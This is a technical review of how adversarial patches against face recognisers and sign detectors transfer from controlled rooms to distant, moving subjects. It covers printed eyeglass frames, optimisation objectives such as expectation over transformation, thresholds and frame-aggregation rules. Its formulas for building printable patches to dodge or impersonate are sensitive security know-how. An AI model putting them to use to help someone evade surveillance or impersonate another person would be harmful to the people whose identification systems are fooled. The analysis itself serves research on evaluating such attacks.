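# Transfer of adversarial attacks from controlled face recognition to moving subjects and distant cameras

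## How a camera and a face recogniser turn a person into a decision

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The idea took hold around 2013, when researchers found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a photograph. In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) showed that printed eyeglass frames could let their wearer evade a face recogniser or pass for another person. Early demonstrations like this one put the subject close to a camera, in a room where the researchers controlled the light. A camera in a station hall records people several metres away who walk, turn their heads and pass behind one another. Whether an attack made for the room still works in the hall depends on the steps between a face and a decision, many of which are simple optics and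 arithmetic.

### What the attacker changes

A network's loss is a number that measures how far its output lies from the correct answer. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to make the loss large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as

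maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S

where x is the image, y its correct label, θ the parameters, L the loss and δ the change. S is the set of changes open to the attacker; in their experiments, no pixel could move by more than a small amount ε. The fast gradient sign method approximates the answer in one step. It works out, for every pixel, whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss, and moves the pixel by ε in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside S after each. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single test images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack working from gradients alone would do much better.

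Nobody can adjust every pixel of a recording by standing in front of the camera, so a physical attack needs a different S. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the altered image as

x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where the mask M equals 1 inside a chosen region and 0 everywhere else, and p is the pattern that fills the region. The pattern may be as garish as the attacker likes, because its confinement to one place takes over the role that smallness played before. When someone prints or displays such a pattern, it is an adversarial patch. A digital attack edits the pixels that a model receives. A physical attack changes the scene or its light and leaves the camera to record it.

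Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box tests are useful mainly as a worst case. Someone who walks past another organisation's camera normally has neither the model nor a way to read its scores, so even black-box tests, which usually assume unlimited queries, can overstate what that person could do.

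An attacker may want to dodge a face recogniser or to impersonate someone. *Adversarial Generative Nets* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2018) defines dodging as being taken for an arbitrary other person and impersonation as being taken for one chosen person, and it counts every successful impersonation as a dodge too. That definition of dodging suits a classifier that must always pick a name from its list. Many working systems can also answer that nobody on file matches, and a person dodges those simply by not being recognised as himself. Impersonation is usually harder, because the attacker's face has to come out near one particular stored face, not merely far from his own.

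Real fraud often involves no optimisation. NIST reports that the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification in the second half of 2020, including masks, deepfakes and photographs or videos of other people. Showing a biometric camera a false or disguised face is called a presentation attack, whether or not the attacker used optimisation. A mask that covers the whole face works because it hides the wearer's own face, so its success is poor evidence about optimised patterns.

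### Two things called transfer

Researchers use "transfer" to mean two things. In cross-model transfer, an attack made on one model also works on another. In cross-condition transfer, an attack made for one set of imaging conditions also works at a different distance, angle or speed, or in different light. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the first transferability and the second robustness. An attack can have one without the other. For example, a patch might fool five models on the photograph it was optimised for, but none of them once the wearer steps back two metres.

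A partial explanation for cross-model transfer is that separately trained face models seem to arrange faces in much the same way, up to a change of coordinates. *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared the vectors that different models compute for faces. When vectors from two models were matched directly, the right person came first less than 1% of the time. After a simple alignment between the two vector spaces, such as a linear map, the rate rose to roughly 90% on one collection of faces and close to 100% on two others. A pattern that moves a face in a damaging direction for one model therefore has a fair chance of doing so for another. This is an inference from ordinary faces, however, and an optimised pattern may exploit quirks that the models do not share.

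Similar geometry inside the models does not help an attack survive a change of distance or light. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) argue in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* that digital perturbations usually fail in the physical world, for reasons mostly unrelated to the recogniser. Printing loses fine detail, light and lenses vary, a body bends as it moves, and several cameras with different settings may record the same person. To compensate, attackers favour smooth patterns in printable colours and optimise over many simulated views at once, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

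It is useful to report both kinds of transfer separately. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of patches along the edges of traffic signs, found a success rate of nearly 80% in the white-box setting and some transfer to other models. The success rate stayed comparable across viewing angles but fell with distance. A single average would have hidden this difference between angle and distance, which matters to anyone using a real camera.

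### From the frame to a face crop

A face recogniser reduces a scene to a much smaller set of numbers before it compares faces. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of facial recognition, describes a reduction from about two million pixel values in a surveillance scene to five facial landmarks, then to an aligned crop of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to one similarity score. An attack must remain effective through all of these steps or make one of them fail.

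First, a detector searches the frame and draws a box around each face. Detectors fail quite often even when there is no attacker. Das, Yadav and colleagues (2026) collected faces from an 8-megapixel indoor dome camera for *CVBL-CCTV-Face Dataset for Real-World Face Enhancement and Recognition in Surveillance*. Their examples include frames in which MTCNN, a common detector, missed the face or put its box around a hand or some toes. They blame low resolution, changing light, motion blur, obstructions and pose. A missed detection is as good as a wrong match for a dodger, because no comparison takes place, but it is useless to an impersonator.

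The software then aligns the face. It locates a few landmarks, typically the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, and rotates, scales and shifts the image until they sit in standard positions. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) cites an increase in accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63% for FaceNet, Google's 2015 recogniser, when alignment followed detection. Alignment corrects some variation, such as a tilted head, that would otherwise disrupt an adversarial pattern the person is wearing. But simple rotation and rescaling cannot recover the half of a face or patch that has turned away from the lens.

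The software then resizes the crop, because each model accepts only one input size, commonly between 112 and 224 pixels a side. *ArcFace* (2018), which describes a model that many later systems use, worked with 112 × 112 pixels. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) used a version of FaceNet that needs 160 × 160. *FaceNet* (2015) reports training on 220 × 220 pixels, with very little loss of performance for faces down to 120 × 120 and acceptable results at 80 × 80. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels. *Effect of Lossy Compression Algorithms on Face Image Quality and Recognition* (2023), for example, shrank its 250-pixel crops by bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel as a weighted average of the nearest old ones.

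Resizing the face crop hardly affects recognition. In *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression*, a technical report from the biometrics vendor Innovatrics, Hurtik and Sochor (2026) found that shrinking a crop to 112 pixels left the vectors of most models almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, though one model fell to 0.90. Resizing matters more to an attacker who relies on very fine texture, because it removes detail too fine for the smaller crop, even when the camera has recorded that detail perfectly.

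### From the crop to a match

The model turns the crop into an embedding, a vector that stands for the face. ArcFace's embedding has 512 numbers and, after scaling to a fixed length, is a point on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. During training, Deng and colleagues added a penalty to the angle between each face and the centre of its own identity. This forces images of one person into a tight cluster and pushes different people apart. To compare two faces, the software computes the cosine of the angle between their vectors a and b:

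similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two face vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In verification, the system compares the subject's face vector with the stored vector of the person the subject claims to be. In identification, it compares the subject's vector with those of everyone in the gallery.

The system decides whether two faces match by comparing their similarity with a threshold, which the operator sets according to which errors are tolerable. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it rejects. Moving the threshold to lower one rate raises the other. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) lists thresholds for ArcFace as distances,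 where smaller means more alike: below 0.76 for one false match in 1,000 comparisons, below 0.69 for one in 10,000, and below 0.62 for one in 100,000. Large galleries need the stricter thresholds because, at one false match in 10,000 comparisons, a search through 10,000 enrolled people would produce about one false match on average.

Two surveillance systems from 2026 both use ArcFace embeddings but set very different match thresholds. *City Sentinel* (2026) declares a match when the cosine similarity exceeds 0.35, a value found by experiment. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), which searches crowds for missing people, requires 0.72. Suppose a patch lowers a wearer's similarity to his own photograph from 0.80 to 0.50. *Drishti* would miss him, but *City Sentinel* would still identify him. An impersonator who reached 0.50 against his target would fool *City Sentinel* but not *Drishti*. An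 attack's success rate therefore means little without the threshold, and the threshold should be reported with its error rate. *Drishti* chose its threshold using 200 test pairs, far too few to measure a false match rate of one in 10,000.

Attacks often shift the similarity score without changing the decision. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), volunteers wore optimised face paint, and the median similarity to their own photographs shifted markedly towards the decision thresholds, but not always far enough to cause an error. The test scenario was easy for the recogniser, so the same paint might work better where the score starts lower, for instance at a distance.

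### What distance and motion leave of a face

Geometry partly determines how much lower the score starts. The figures in the next paragraphs are this report's own calculations for an idealised camera without lens distortion. The camera's image is 1,920 pixels wide and spans 90 degrees, which gives a focal length of 960 pixels (half the width divided by the tangent of 45 degrees). An object's width in pixels is then 960 times its real width, divided by its distance. The person's face is 16 cm wide. He walks across the view at 1.4 m/s, so he moves 28 mm during each 1/50 s exposure.

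| Distance | Width of the face | Covered by one pixel | Smear from walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 307 pixels | 0.5 mm | 54 pixels |
| 1.4 m | 110 pixels | 1.5 mm | 19 pixels |
| 5 m | 31 pixels | 5 mm | 5 pixels |
| 10 m | 15 pixels | 10 mm | 3 pixels |

Up to about 1.4 m, the camera delivers at least the 112 pixels that an ArcFace-type model takes as input, so the model's input size limits the detail, while at longer distances the camera does. At 5 m the software stretches 31 pixels to 112, but interpolation cannot recover detail that the sensor missed. A light and a dark stripe need at least one pixel each, so at this distance any pattern that repeats more finely than about 10 mm blurs into an even tone (an iris, roughly 12 mm wide, gets about two pixels). Most of the effect of a patch optimised at half a metre may come from detail this fine.

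A lens with ten times the focal length makes the face at 5 m span 307 pixels again, but the smear also grows tenfold, to 54 pixels. The walker moves 28 mm during the exposure, which is 17.5% of the width of his face at any distance and through any lens, or about 20 pixels after resizing to 112 pixels. For someone crossing the camera's view, only a shorter exposure or a slower walk reduces this smear. Someone who walks straight towards the camera from 5 m changes in apparent size by about half a percent during the exposure, which is negligible. A camera at the end of a corridor therefore blurs a worn pattern much less than one that looks across it.

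The lens also does not change the viewpoint, so a camera under the ceiling records the top of a bowed head whatever its focal length. Compression remains too, and it can help either the attacker or the defender. Hurtik and Sochor compressed face crops to about a kilobyte and found that this weakened perturbations made without access to the target model. JPEG 2000 removed the perturbations best but also damaged identity most on clean faces. They tested digital perturbations on still images, so the finding applies to printed patches in compressed video only by analogy.

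Distance thus degrades both the attack and the recogniser, which makes dodging results from far away harder to interpret. Das and colleagues tested a recogniser on real camera footage with no attack. They matched each low-quality face to the nearest identity among the reference photographs, and 62.6% of these matches were correct. Face-sharpening software raised the figure to 70.1% at best when trained on artificially degraded photographs, but training it on the real footage mostly reduced accuracy. The embedding model was an older one, and a current one might do better. Even so, without sharpening, the dodging rate on that footage would have been more than a third with no attack at all. Any claim that a patch works at a distance therefore needs a comparison with the same walk without the patch. Impersonators don't benefit in the same way, because a poor image is rarely mistaken for the one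 person they have chosen.

### One frame or the whole pass

A walking person appears in many frames, which makes dodging harder and impersonation easier if the system acts on any single match. If a system raises an alarm as soon as one frame matches a name on its watchlist, a person on the list must dodge in every frame. If his patch works in 90% of frames and the frames are independent, his chance of getting through 30 of them, or one second of ordinary video, is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. An impersonator at a door that opens at the first match needs only one good frame. If he succeeds in 10% of frames, again independently, his chance of at least one match in 30 is about 96%. The per-frame success rate can therefore greatly overstate how well a dodging attack works and understate the danger of an impersonation.

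Real frames are not independent. At 30 frames per second, a walker advances less than 5 cm between frames. The print, light and camera stay the same and the pose barely changes, so successes and failures come in runs. If all 30 frames were identical, the dodger's chance of passing unrecognised would be 90%. If the patch always worked in the 27 nearest frames and never in the 3 farthest, the average would still be 90%, but his chance would be zero. An experimenter can't work out his chance from the per-frame success rate alone, and has to film whole passes and count how many succeed.

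The rule that combines the frames matters just as much, because the same film of the same patch could count as a failure under one rule and a success under another. *City Sentinel* and *Drishti*, as their developers describe them, compare single detections, so one score over the threshold is enough for a match. When Deng and colleagues tested ArcFace on video, they averaged the embeddings of all frames and compared the average. Under that rule, if an impersonator resembles the target in only one frame out of 30, that frame contributes a thirtieth of the average and will seldom produce a match. Someone trying to avoid recognition can still succeed despite a few bad frames, as long as the average stays far enough from his stored face.

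Published studies measure the success of an attack in different ways. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) tested an optimised patch on the foreheads of 10 participants and reported the share of frames in which the model misidentified them. In several frames, the model rated the wearer as more similar to strangers than to his own reference photograph. This shows that the patch can confuse the model in the physical world, but not how many of the ten could have passed a watchlist camera without being identified. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates over video frames do not allow a fair comparison of patches, and instead averages the highest detection score of each frame. This is a better way to rank patches filmed under the same conditions, but it doesn't show whether a wearer would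 stay undetected, because the average can be low even if he is detected in one frame.

*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) judges success by subject rather than by frame. It fixes the false match rate at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, takes an 8-second clip of each subject with and without the attack, and compares the frames within each clip with one another. The attack counts as successful for a subject if the false non-match rate rises. Fixing the false match rate is sound practice and makes the results comparable across models, but the success criterion is lenient. A subject whose false non-match rate rose from 1% to 2% would count as a success, even though the recogniser would still match him in nearly every comparison. The study repeats its estimate on ten random selections of frames and reports the spread, which reflects variation due to frame selection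 but not differences between people. The 12,000 frames come from 50 subjects, so the sample size for estimating how many people such an attack would hide is 50.

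## Printed eyeglass frames in a controlled room

When Sharif and colleagues printed their eyeglass frames in 2016, most work on adversarial examples still assumed an attacker who could edit a model's input directly. They wanted something a person could wear into a building and explain away if stopped. Glasses suited both aims because many people wear them, and a printed paper front on an ordinary pair can carry a pattern. The attack was white-box, so the team could compute how every pixel of the frames affected each recogniser's output.

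The researchers started from a published 39-layer network trained to recognise 2,622 celebrities. None of the people who would wear the frames were among them, and testing whether someone can dodge recognition requires a system that can otherwise recognise that person. The researchers therefore kept most of the network and trained a new final stage twice, once for ten people (five from their laboratory and five celebrities) and once for 143 (three of the researchers and 140 celebrities). On held-out photographs without any attack, the two models identified the right person 97.43% and 96.75% of the time.

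### Why the attack moved from the face to the frames

In a digital trial, the team let the attack change any pixel on the face. Every dodging and impersonation attempt succeeded, with an average change of only 1.7 per pixel, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. When the team printed a perturbation and scanned it back in, that process alone introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times the size of the attack. A camera would add more error than a scanner, which captures flat paper under even light. It is also impossible to recolour skin precisely enough to reproduce such small changes.

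Frames cover only about 6.5% of the aligned face image, but the attacker may use any colour inside that area, so the change can be far larger than the printing error. In digital tests, restricting the change to the frames barely reduced the attack's success. Frames succeeded in every dodging attempt and in every impersonation attempt against the two smaller models, and in 91.67% of impersonation attempts against the 2,622-name model. The team suspected that the last rate was lower because, with so many identities, other people's faces sometimes lay between the attacker and the target.

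### What the optimisation rewards

To impersonate a target t, the attacker looks for the pattern r that solves

minimise Σ loss(x + r, t) + κ₁ · TV(r) + κ₂ · NPS(r), with the sum taken over all photographs x in X

X is a set of photographs of the wearer. The loss is small when the model gives the target's name a high probability, and summing it over the set favours a pattern that works on many photographs over one that fits a single photograph perfectly. For dodging, the first term becomes minus the loss for the wearer's own name, so the search lowers the probability of the correct name. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the other two terms.

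TV stands for total variation:

TV(r) = Σ √((r(i,j) − r(i+1,j))² + (r(i,j) − r(i,j+1))²)

where r(i,j) is the pixel in row i and column j. The sum is low when neighbouring pixels have similar values. Cameras record abrupt jumps between neighbours poorly, so a smooth pattern has a better chance of reaching the model intact, and it also looks more like a real pair of glasses.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours outside the printer's range. A pixel's score is the product of the distances between its colour and each colour in a list of printable ones, so it is zero if the colour is on the list. The NPS is the sum of the scores of all pixels. To make the list, the team photographed a printed palette and reduced the colours in the photograph to 30 representative ones.

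At each step of the search, the program also moved the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. This is a narrow form of expectation over transformation. If a face 16 cm wide fills the model's 224-pixel input, three pixels correspond to about 2 mm. That range covers glasses slipping down the nose, but not the wearer walking away from the camera.

Total variation is similarly limited, because it compares only adjacent pixels of the crop. With the idealised camera described earlier, a face at 5 m is 31 pixels wide, so one camera pixel averages a square about seven crop pixels across. The frames cover about 3,260 pixels in the full crop but only about 60 in the camera's image. A pattern can be smooth by this measure and still lose most of its detail at that distance.

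### Three wearers at a fixed distance

Three of the authors wore the printed frames in a room without exterior windows. They stood at a fixed distance from the camera, which the paper does not give in metres, kept a neutral expression and changed their pose slightly. Each took part in five sessions of 30 to 50 images. The first session, without frames, supplied the photographs for the optimisation, and the other four were used to test dodging and impersonation against each model. The team therefore tested the attack in the same room, with the same camera and at the same distance, as in the photographs used to create it.

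The percentages below are shares of images. Under "With threshold", an impersonation counts only if the target's probability exceeds 0.85 in the ten-name model or 0.90 in the 143-name model.

| Model | Wearer | Dodging | Target | Impersonation | With threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 names | Third author | 100% | Milla Jovovich | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 names | Second author | 97.22% | First author | 88.00% | 75.00% |
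| 10 names | First author | 80.00% | Clive Owen | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 names | Third author | 100% | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 names | Second author | 100% | Colin Powell | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 names | First author | 100% | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

The impersonations had an average success rate of 68%, but none had a rate close to that. Four worked in most images and two in about one image in six. According to the paper, one in six may be enough at a door that allows unlimited attempts, but probably not for deceiving a surveillance system. A threshold blocks the two weak impersonations entirely, but it also rejects some genuine faces. At 0.85, the ten-name model accepted only 92.31% of genuine faces.

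The first author reached his 80% only after the team enlarged the frames to cover 10% of the image, which also made them more conspicuous. With frames of the normal size, none of his images fooled the ten-name model. He also needed the larger frames for his attempt at Clive Owen. The team's explanation is that he was the only person who wore glasses in the ten-name model's training photographs. The model had apparently learned to associate glasses with him, so putting on another pair made him easier to recognise.

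If that explanation is right, it also casts doubt on some of the successes. Any glasses might have made the other two wearers harder to recognise. The second author's randomly chosen target in the ten-name model was the man the model associated with glasses, which may partly explain her 88%. The baseline photographs showed bare faces, all correctly recognised, so they can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of wearing any frames.

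Other evidence suggests that glasses themselves can have a considerable effect. When the same team tested the commercial service Face++, digitally adding glasses in random colours was enough for dodging on several images. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) used a generative model to alter facial attributes and found that changes to eyeglasses were highly effective in attacks on the face recogniser ArcFace.

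The team also ran a black-box test on Face++. They trained the service on the same ten people, then used a search program to adjust the glasses based only on the three most likely names and their scores, as returned by the service. All four impersonations succeeded, after 25 to 134 queries on average. This shows that an attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals, but the team never printed these glasses, so the test doesn't show that the attack would work through a camera.

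The physical test did not vary the distance, camera or lighting, and the subjects did not walk. The team acknowledged that someone under street surveillance may not be able to control the light or the distance. Some later work on stickers and masks was also limited to controlled conditions, including all the experiments in the 2025 paper *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*.

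### A closed list of names

Both models in the 2016 test divide a total probability of 1 among a fixed list of names. The ten-name model will therefore identify a stranger as one of the ten unless a threshold rejects the match. Someone trying to avoid recognition needs only one of the nine other names to score slightly higher than his own, and any probability his own name loses goes to the others.

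Most current recognisers use embeddings and score each stored face separately, so an operator can enrol a new person by storing one more vector, without retraining. To avoid being recognised by such a system, an attacker has to bring their own match score below a fixed threshold, which may require a much larger change than making one other person score slightly higher. To impersonate someone, the attacker has to get close enough to the target's stored face, regardless of how the other faces score. A probability of 0.85 only means that the target scored higher than the other names on the list, whereas the ArcFace thresholds in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* correspond to stated rates of false matches. There is no way to convert the 2016 success rates into rates for a system that uses embeddings.

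*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models* (2021) later tested adversarial frames on the embedding models FaceNet, CosFace and ArcFace and on two commercial services, and reached the same conclusions for verification as for identification. Anecdotally, several volunteers who wore the optimised face paint from *Adversarial Camouflage* said that Face ID would no longer unlock their phones, though heavy paint of any design might have had the same effect. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of ways to hide a face from recognition, reports that the field still lacks standard benchmarks that cover video from several viewpoints, and studies of how well attacks work when thresholds change or strangers may appear.

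### Turning heads and changing light

In their follow-up, *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019) first fixed the problem with plain glasses. They digitally added ordinary frames to test photographs, which caused misidentification in 7.81% of cases for a network that recognised ten people and 26.87% for one that recognised 143. Both networks were built on the same base network as in 2016. Adding pictures with glasses to the training data reduced these rates to about 3% and 5%. The rates remained higher, at 14% and 22%, for two other networks based on OpenFace, a smaller open-source recogniser.

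The method of making the pattern also changed. A generator network produced eyeglass designs, and a second network, trained on thousands of real designs, classified them as real or generated. The generator was trained to fool both this second network and the face recogniser. In an online survey of 301 people, participants judged 45% of the designs made for physical attacks to be real, compared with 34% of designs from the 2016 method and 61% of real designs.

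Three authors again acted as the attackers, at a fixed distance in a room without exterior windows. In one experiment they moved their heads up and down, from side to side and in a circle, by an average of 13 degrees vertically and 17 horizontally. In another they kept still while the light varied from about 110 to 850 lux, roughly the range from a dim corridor to a bright shop. The team did not vary pose and light together.

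With moving heads, the new eyeglass frames dodged recognition in 97% of video frames on average, and in 81% in the worst of the twelve cases. These rates are far above those for ordinary glasses, so the pattern itself clearly caused most of the effect. The 2016 method, repeated under the same conditions, averaged 67%. Its lower average comes almost entirely from one wearer, the first author, whose frames had failed at their normal size in 2016. With the old method, he scored 0% against three networks and 36% against the fourth, while the other two wearers averaged about 95%. With the new method, he reached 81 to 100%.

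The impersonation results are harder to judge. The listed success rates average 68% of video frames for the new method and 31% for the old. But when an impersonation failed, usually because the eyeglasses needed colours too extreme to print, the team tried another randomly chosen target. They tried 22 targets to get the 12 results in the table, one of which counts as a success at only 3% of video frames. If the 10 abandoned targets had all scored zero, the new method's average across all 22 would be about 37%. The team apparently tested the old method only on targets where the new one had already worked, which would bias the comparison against the old method. Under the stricter thresholds the team had set for each network, four of the 12 impersonations failed in every video frame.

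Changing the light made little difference, with average success rates of 96% for dodging and 61% for impersonation, but only because the team had measured how the printed colours changed with brightness and built this into the optimisation. Without that step, the first author's dodging rate fell from 88% to 40%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The 2016 method did poorly in informal trials in changing light.

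Head angle affected success more than lighting did. In a regression on all the physical images, each degree that the face turned up, down or sideways multiplied the odds of success by about 0.94 for the two networks descended from the 2016 models, so at 10 degrees the odds were just over half those for a face looking straight ahead. But for OpenFace, tilting the head up or down by 10 degrees tripled the odds, perhaps because that network is already worse at recognising tilted faces. Surveillance cameras often view faces from steeper angles. A camera mounted 1.5 m above a person's face and 3 m in front of it points down at about 27 degrees, well outside the range tested.

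The team also tested whether eyeglass frames made for one type of network worked on the other. Of the video frames that fooled the larger networks, 44 to 52% also fooled OpenFace, while 20 to 28% of those that fooled OpenFace also fooled the larger networks. An attacker who does not know which recogniser a camera feeds would therefore often fail, even with controlled light and distance.

### Frames for a camera that sees in the dark

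Many face recognisers, including those that unlock phones, use near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the visible range. Their cameras have their own lamps and work in darkness, and similar cameras monitor drivers in cars. Near-infrared images vary less with the surrounding light and have one brightness channel instead of three colours, so it seemed plausible that they would be harder to attack. *Accessorize in the Dark* (Cohen and Sharif, 2023) tested this idea with printed frames.

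Their recognisers compare the embedding of a near-infrared image with those of ordinary photographs in a gallery and name the person with the highest cosine similarity, so the attack needs a different loss. For dodging, the loss lowers the wearer's similarity to his own photograph and raises his similarity to whichever other person is currently nearest. For impersonation, it raises his similarity to the target and lowers his similarity to anyone who scores above the target or within 0.2 of it, so that the target keeps a lead if printing weakens the pattern. The test is as closed as the one in 2016, because the system always names the nearest person in the gallery, with no minimum similarity. A dodger therefore needs only to resemble someone else more than himself.

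The attack again uses total variation and printability terms, in adapted form. Because the camera records only shades of grey, the printability term keeps every pixel between 40 and 180 on a 0 to 255 scale, the range that the printed paper could reproduce. The random changes to the frames are again small, with two degrees of rotation, two pixels of movement and a 2% change in size.

Three wearers tested frames against six models in a dark room, with ten images for each attack. Dodging succeeded in 98.33% of images on average and impersonation in 77.77%. The abstract gives a dodging rate of 96.66% or more, but the rate for one undefended model was 93.33%. Training one of the six models against patch attacks cut impersonation to 36.66% but left dodging at 96.66%. The wearers also wore frames in their enrolment images, so the mere presence of glasses is less likely to explain these results than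 those from 2016.

Of the 18 impersonations, 12 succeeded in all ten images and two in none, so success depended mainly on the pairing of wearer and target. The sample is therefore effectively smaller than the number of images. Each model's impersonation rate is based on three pairings, and one pairing that fails in all ten images lowers it by 33 points. This may be why printed frames did better against the full gallery of about 360 people (96.66%) than against the 100-person version of the same model (66.66%), although digital attacks had done better against the smaller gallery, as one would expect.

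Printing also weakened transfer between models. Among three closely related models, dodging attacks made for one fooled another in 69 to 100% of cases when applied digitally, but in only 23 to 63% when printed. Frames made for any of these three rarely fooled a fourth model of a different design. A pattern may fool the model it was made for by a wider margin than it fools others, so the same printing error is more likely to make it fail on the others.

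Cohen and Sharif describe their setting as relatively controlled and leave open whether the results would hold for other people and places. The photographs used in the optimisation varied slightly in distance, but neither this study nor the two earlier ones report success rates for particular distances.

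## Road signs seen from a moving car

In the eyeglass tests, the camera stayed at one distance. A camera behind a windscreen may first record a road sign from 70 m away and pass within 2 m of it a few seconds later. Apart from this changing distance, a sign is easier to attack than a face. It is flat and rigid, it faces the traffic, and a US stop sign is about 76 cm wide. With the idealised camera described earlier, the sign spans 60 pixels at 12 m, while a face must be within about 2.5 m to span as many. There is also little motion blur. At 20 mph (32 km/h) a car covers 18 cm during a 1/50 s exposure, which changes the apparent size of a sign 12 m ahead by about 1.5%. Signs therefore isolate the effect of distance better than faces do, and in 2017 two research groups disagreed about how much the changing distance reduces the threat.

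### Signs that stopped working at 1.5 metres

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that adversarial signs pose little danger to a moving car, because it sees each sign from many distances and angles. Their main target was YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), an object detector that finds and labels everything in a frame in a single pass. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign and altered each crop with three white-box methods. Two were the fast gradient sign method and an iterative version of it, which could change each pixel by up to 51 of 255 brightness levels. The third used an optimiser, L-BFGS, to look for a smaller change. The team allowed large changes to give the attacks a good chance of working, but computed each change for a single image at a single size.

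They then printed the crops on A4 paper and photographed each print from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. An A4 sheet is 21 cm wide, so these distances correspond to about 1.8 m and 5.4 m from a full-size sign. To measure how often printing and photographing undid an attack, they used the destruction rate:

d = N(recognised clean, missed after the digital attack, recognised again in the photograph) / N(recognised clean, missed after the digital attack)

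where N is a number of images. A rate of 0% means that every successful digital attack still worked on paper, and 100% means that none did.

| Attack on the sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

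The iterative attack cut detection to less than half the rate for clean signs at 0.5 m, but made almost no difference at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues attributed the weaker effect to the fine texture of the patterns, which the camera could not resolve from farther away.

The result is less certain than the percentages suggest. At 1.5 m the detector missed 72% of the clean signs, so there were few detections left for an attack to prevent. The destruction rates match counts out of 65 and 28, the numbers of clean prints that the detector found at the two distances, so each rate for 1.5 m is probably based on 28 signs. The team also conceded that its attack on YOLO was inefficient, because it pushed all of the detector's outputs towards zero instead of only the stop-sign score.

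A smaller test gave partly opposite results. The team attacked a separate sign classifier, a model that names the sign in a picture without having to find it first. With the fast gradient sign method, the classifier recognized attacked signs at 70% of the rate for unaltered signs at 0.5 m, but at only 23% of that rate at 1.5 m. These patterns were coarser. Lu and colleagues concluded that a pattern works best at a particular distance, not necessarily the shortest, and loses its effect at others.

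They also fixed printed posters over a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector on two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one case it misclassified a sign as a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. They argued from this that a few bad frames do no harm if a car's controller takes a majority vote over recent frames. They left open whether anyone could make a pattern that works from most viewpoints. If not, they wrote, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact.

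### Optimising for many views at once

The attacks that Lu and colleagues tested had not been designed to survive a change of distance. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made that survival part of the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, looks for the altered image x′ that solves

maximise E[ log P(y_t | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], with t drawn at random from T

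x is the original image, and y_t is the label the attacker wants. Each t is a transformation, such as a rotation, a change of size or added noise, and T is the range of transformations the program draws from. P is the probability the model assigns to y_t, and E is the average over all draws. The last term measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets the weight of that difference. The program cannot compute the average exactly, so at every step it draws a new batch of transformations and follows the average gradient over that batch.

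Suppose an attacker ignores the pattern's appearance and cares about three equally likely distances. Pattern A gives the wanted label a probability of 0.98 close up, 0.05 at the middle distance and 0.01 far away. Pattern B gives it 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55. An attack computed only for the close view selects A. EOT compares the average natural logarithms of the probabilities, which are −2.54 for A and −0.54 for B, so it selects B, which makes the wanted label the most likely one at all three distances. Logarithms fall steeply near zero, so EOT heavily penalises a pattern whose probability is close to zero at any one distance.

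Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images this way and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the model gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with optimised colouring and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The model labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59.

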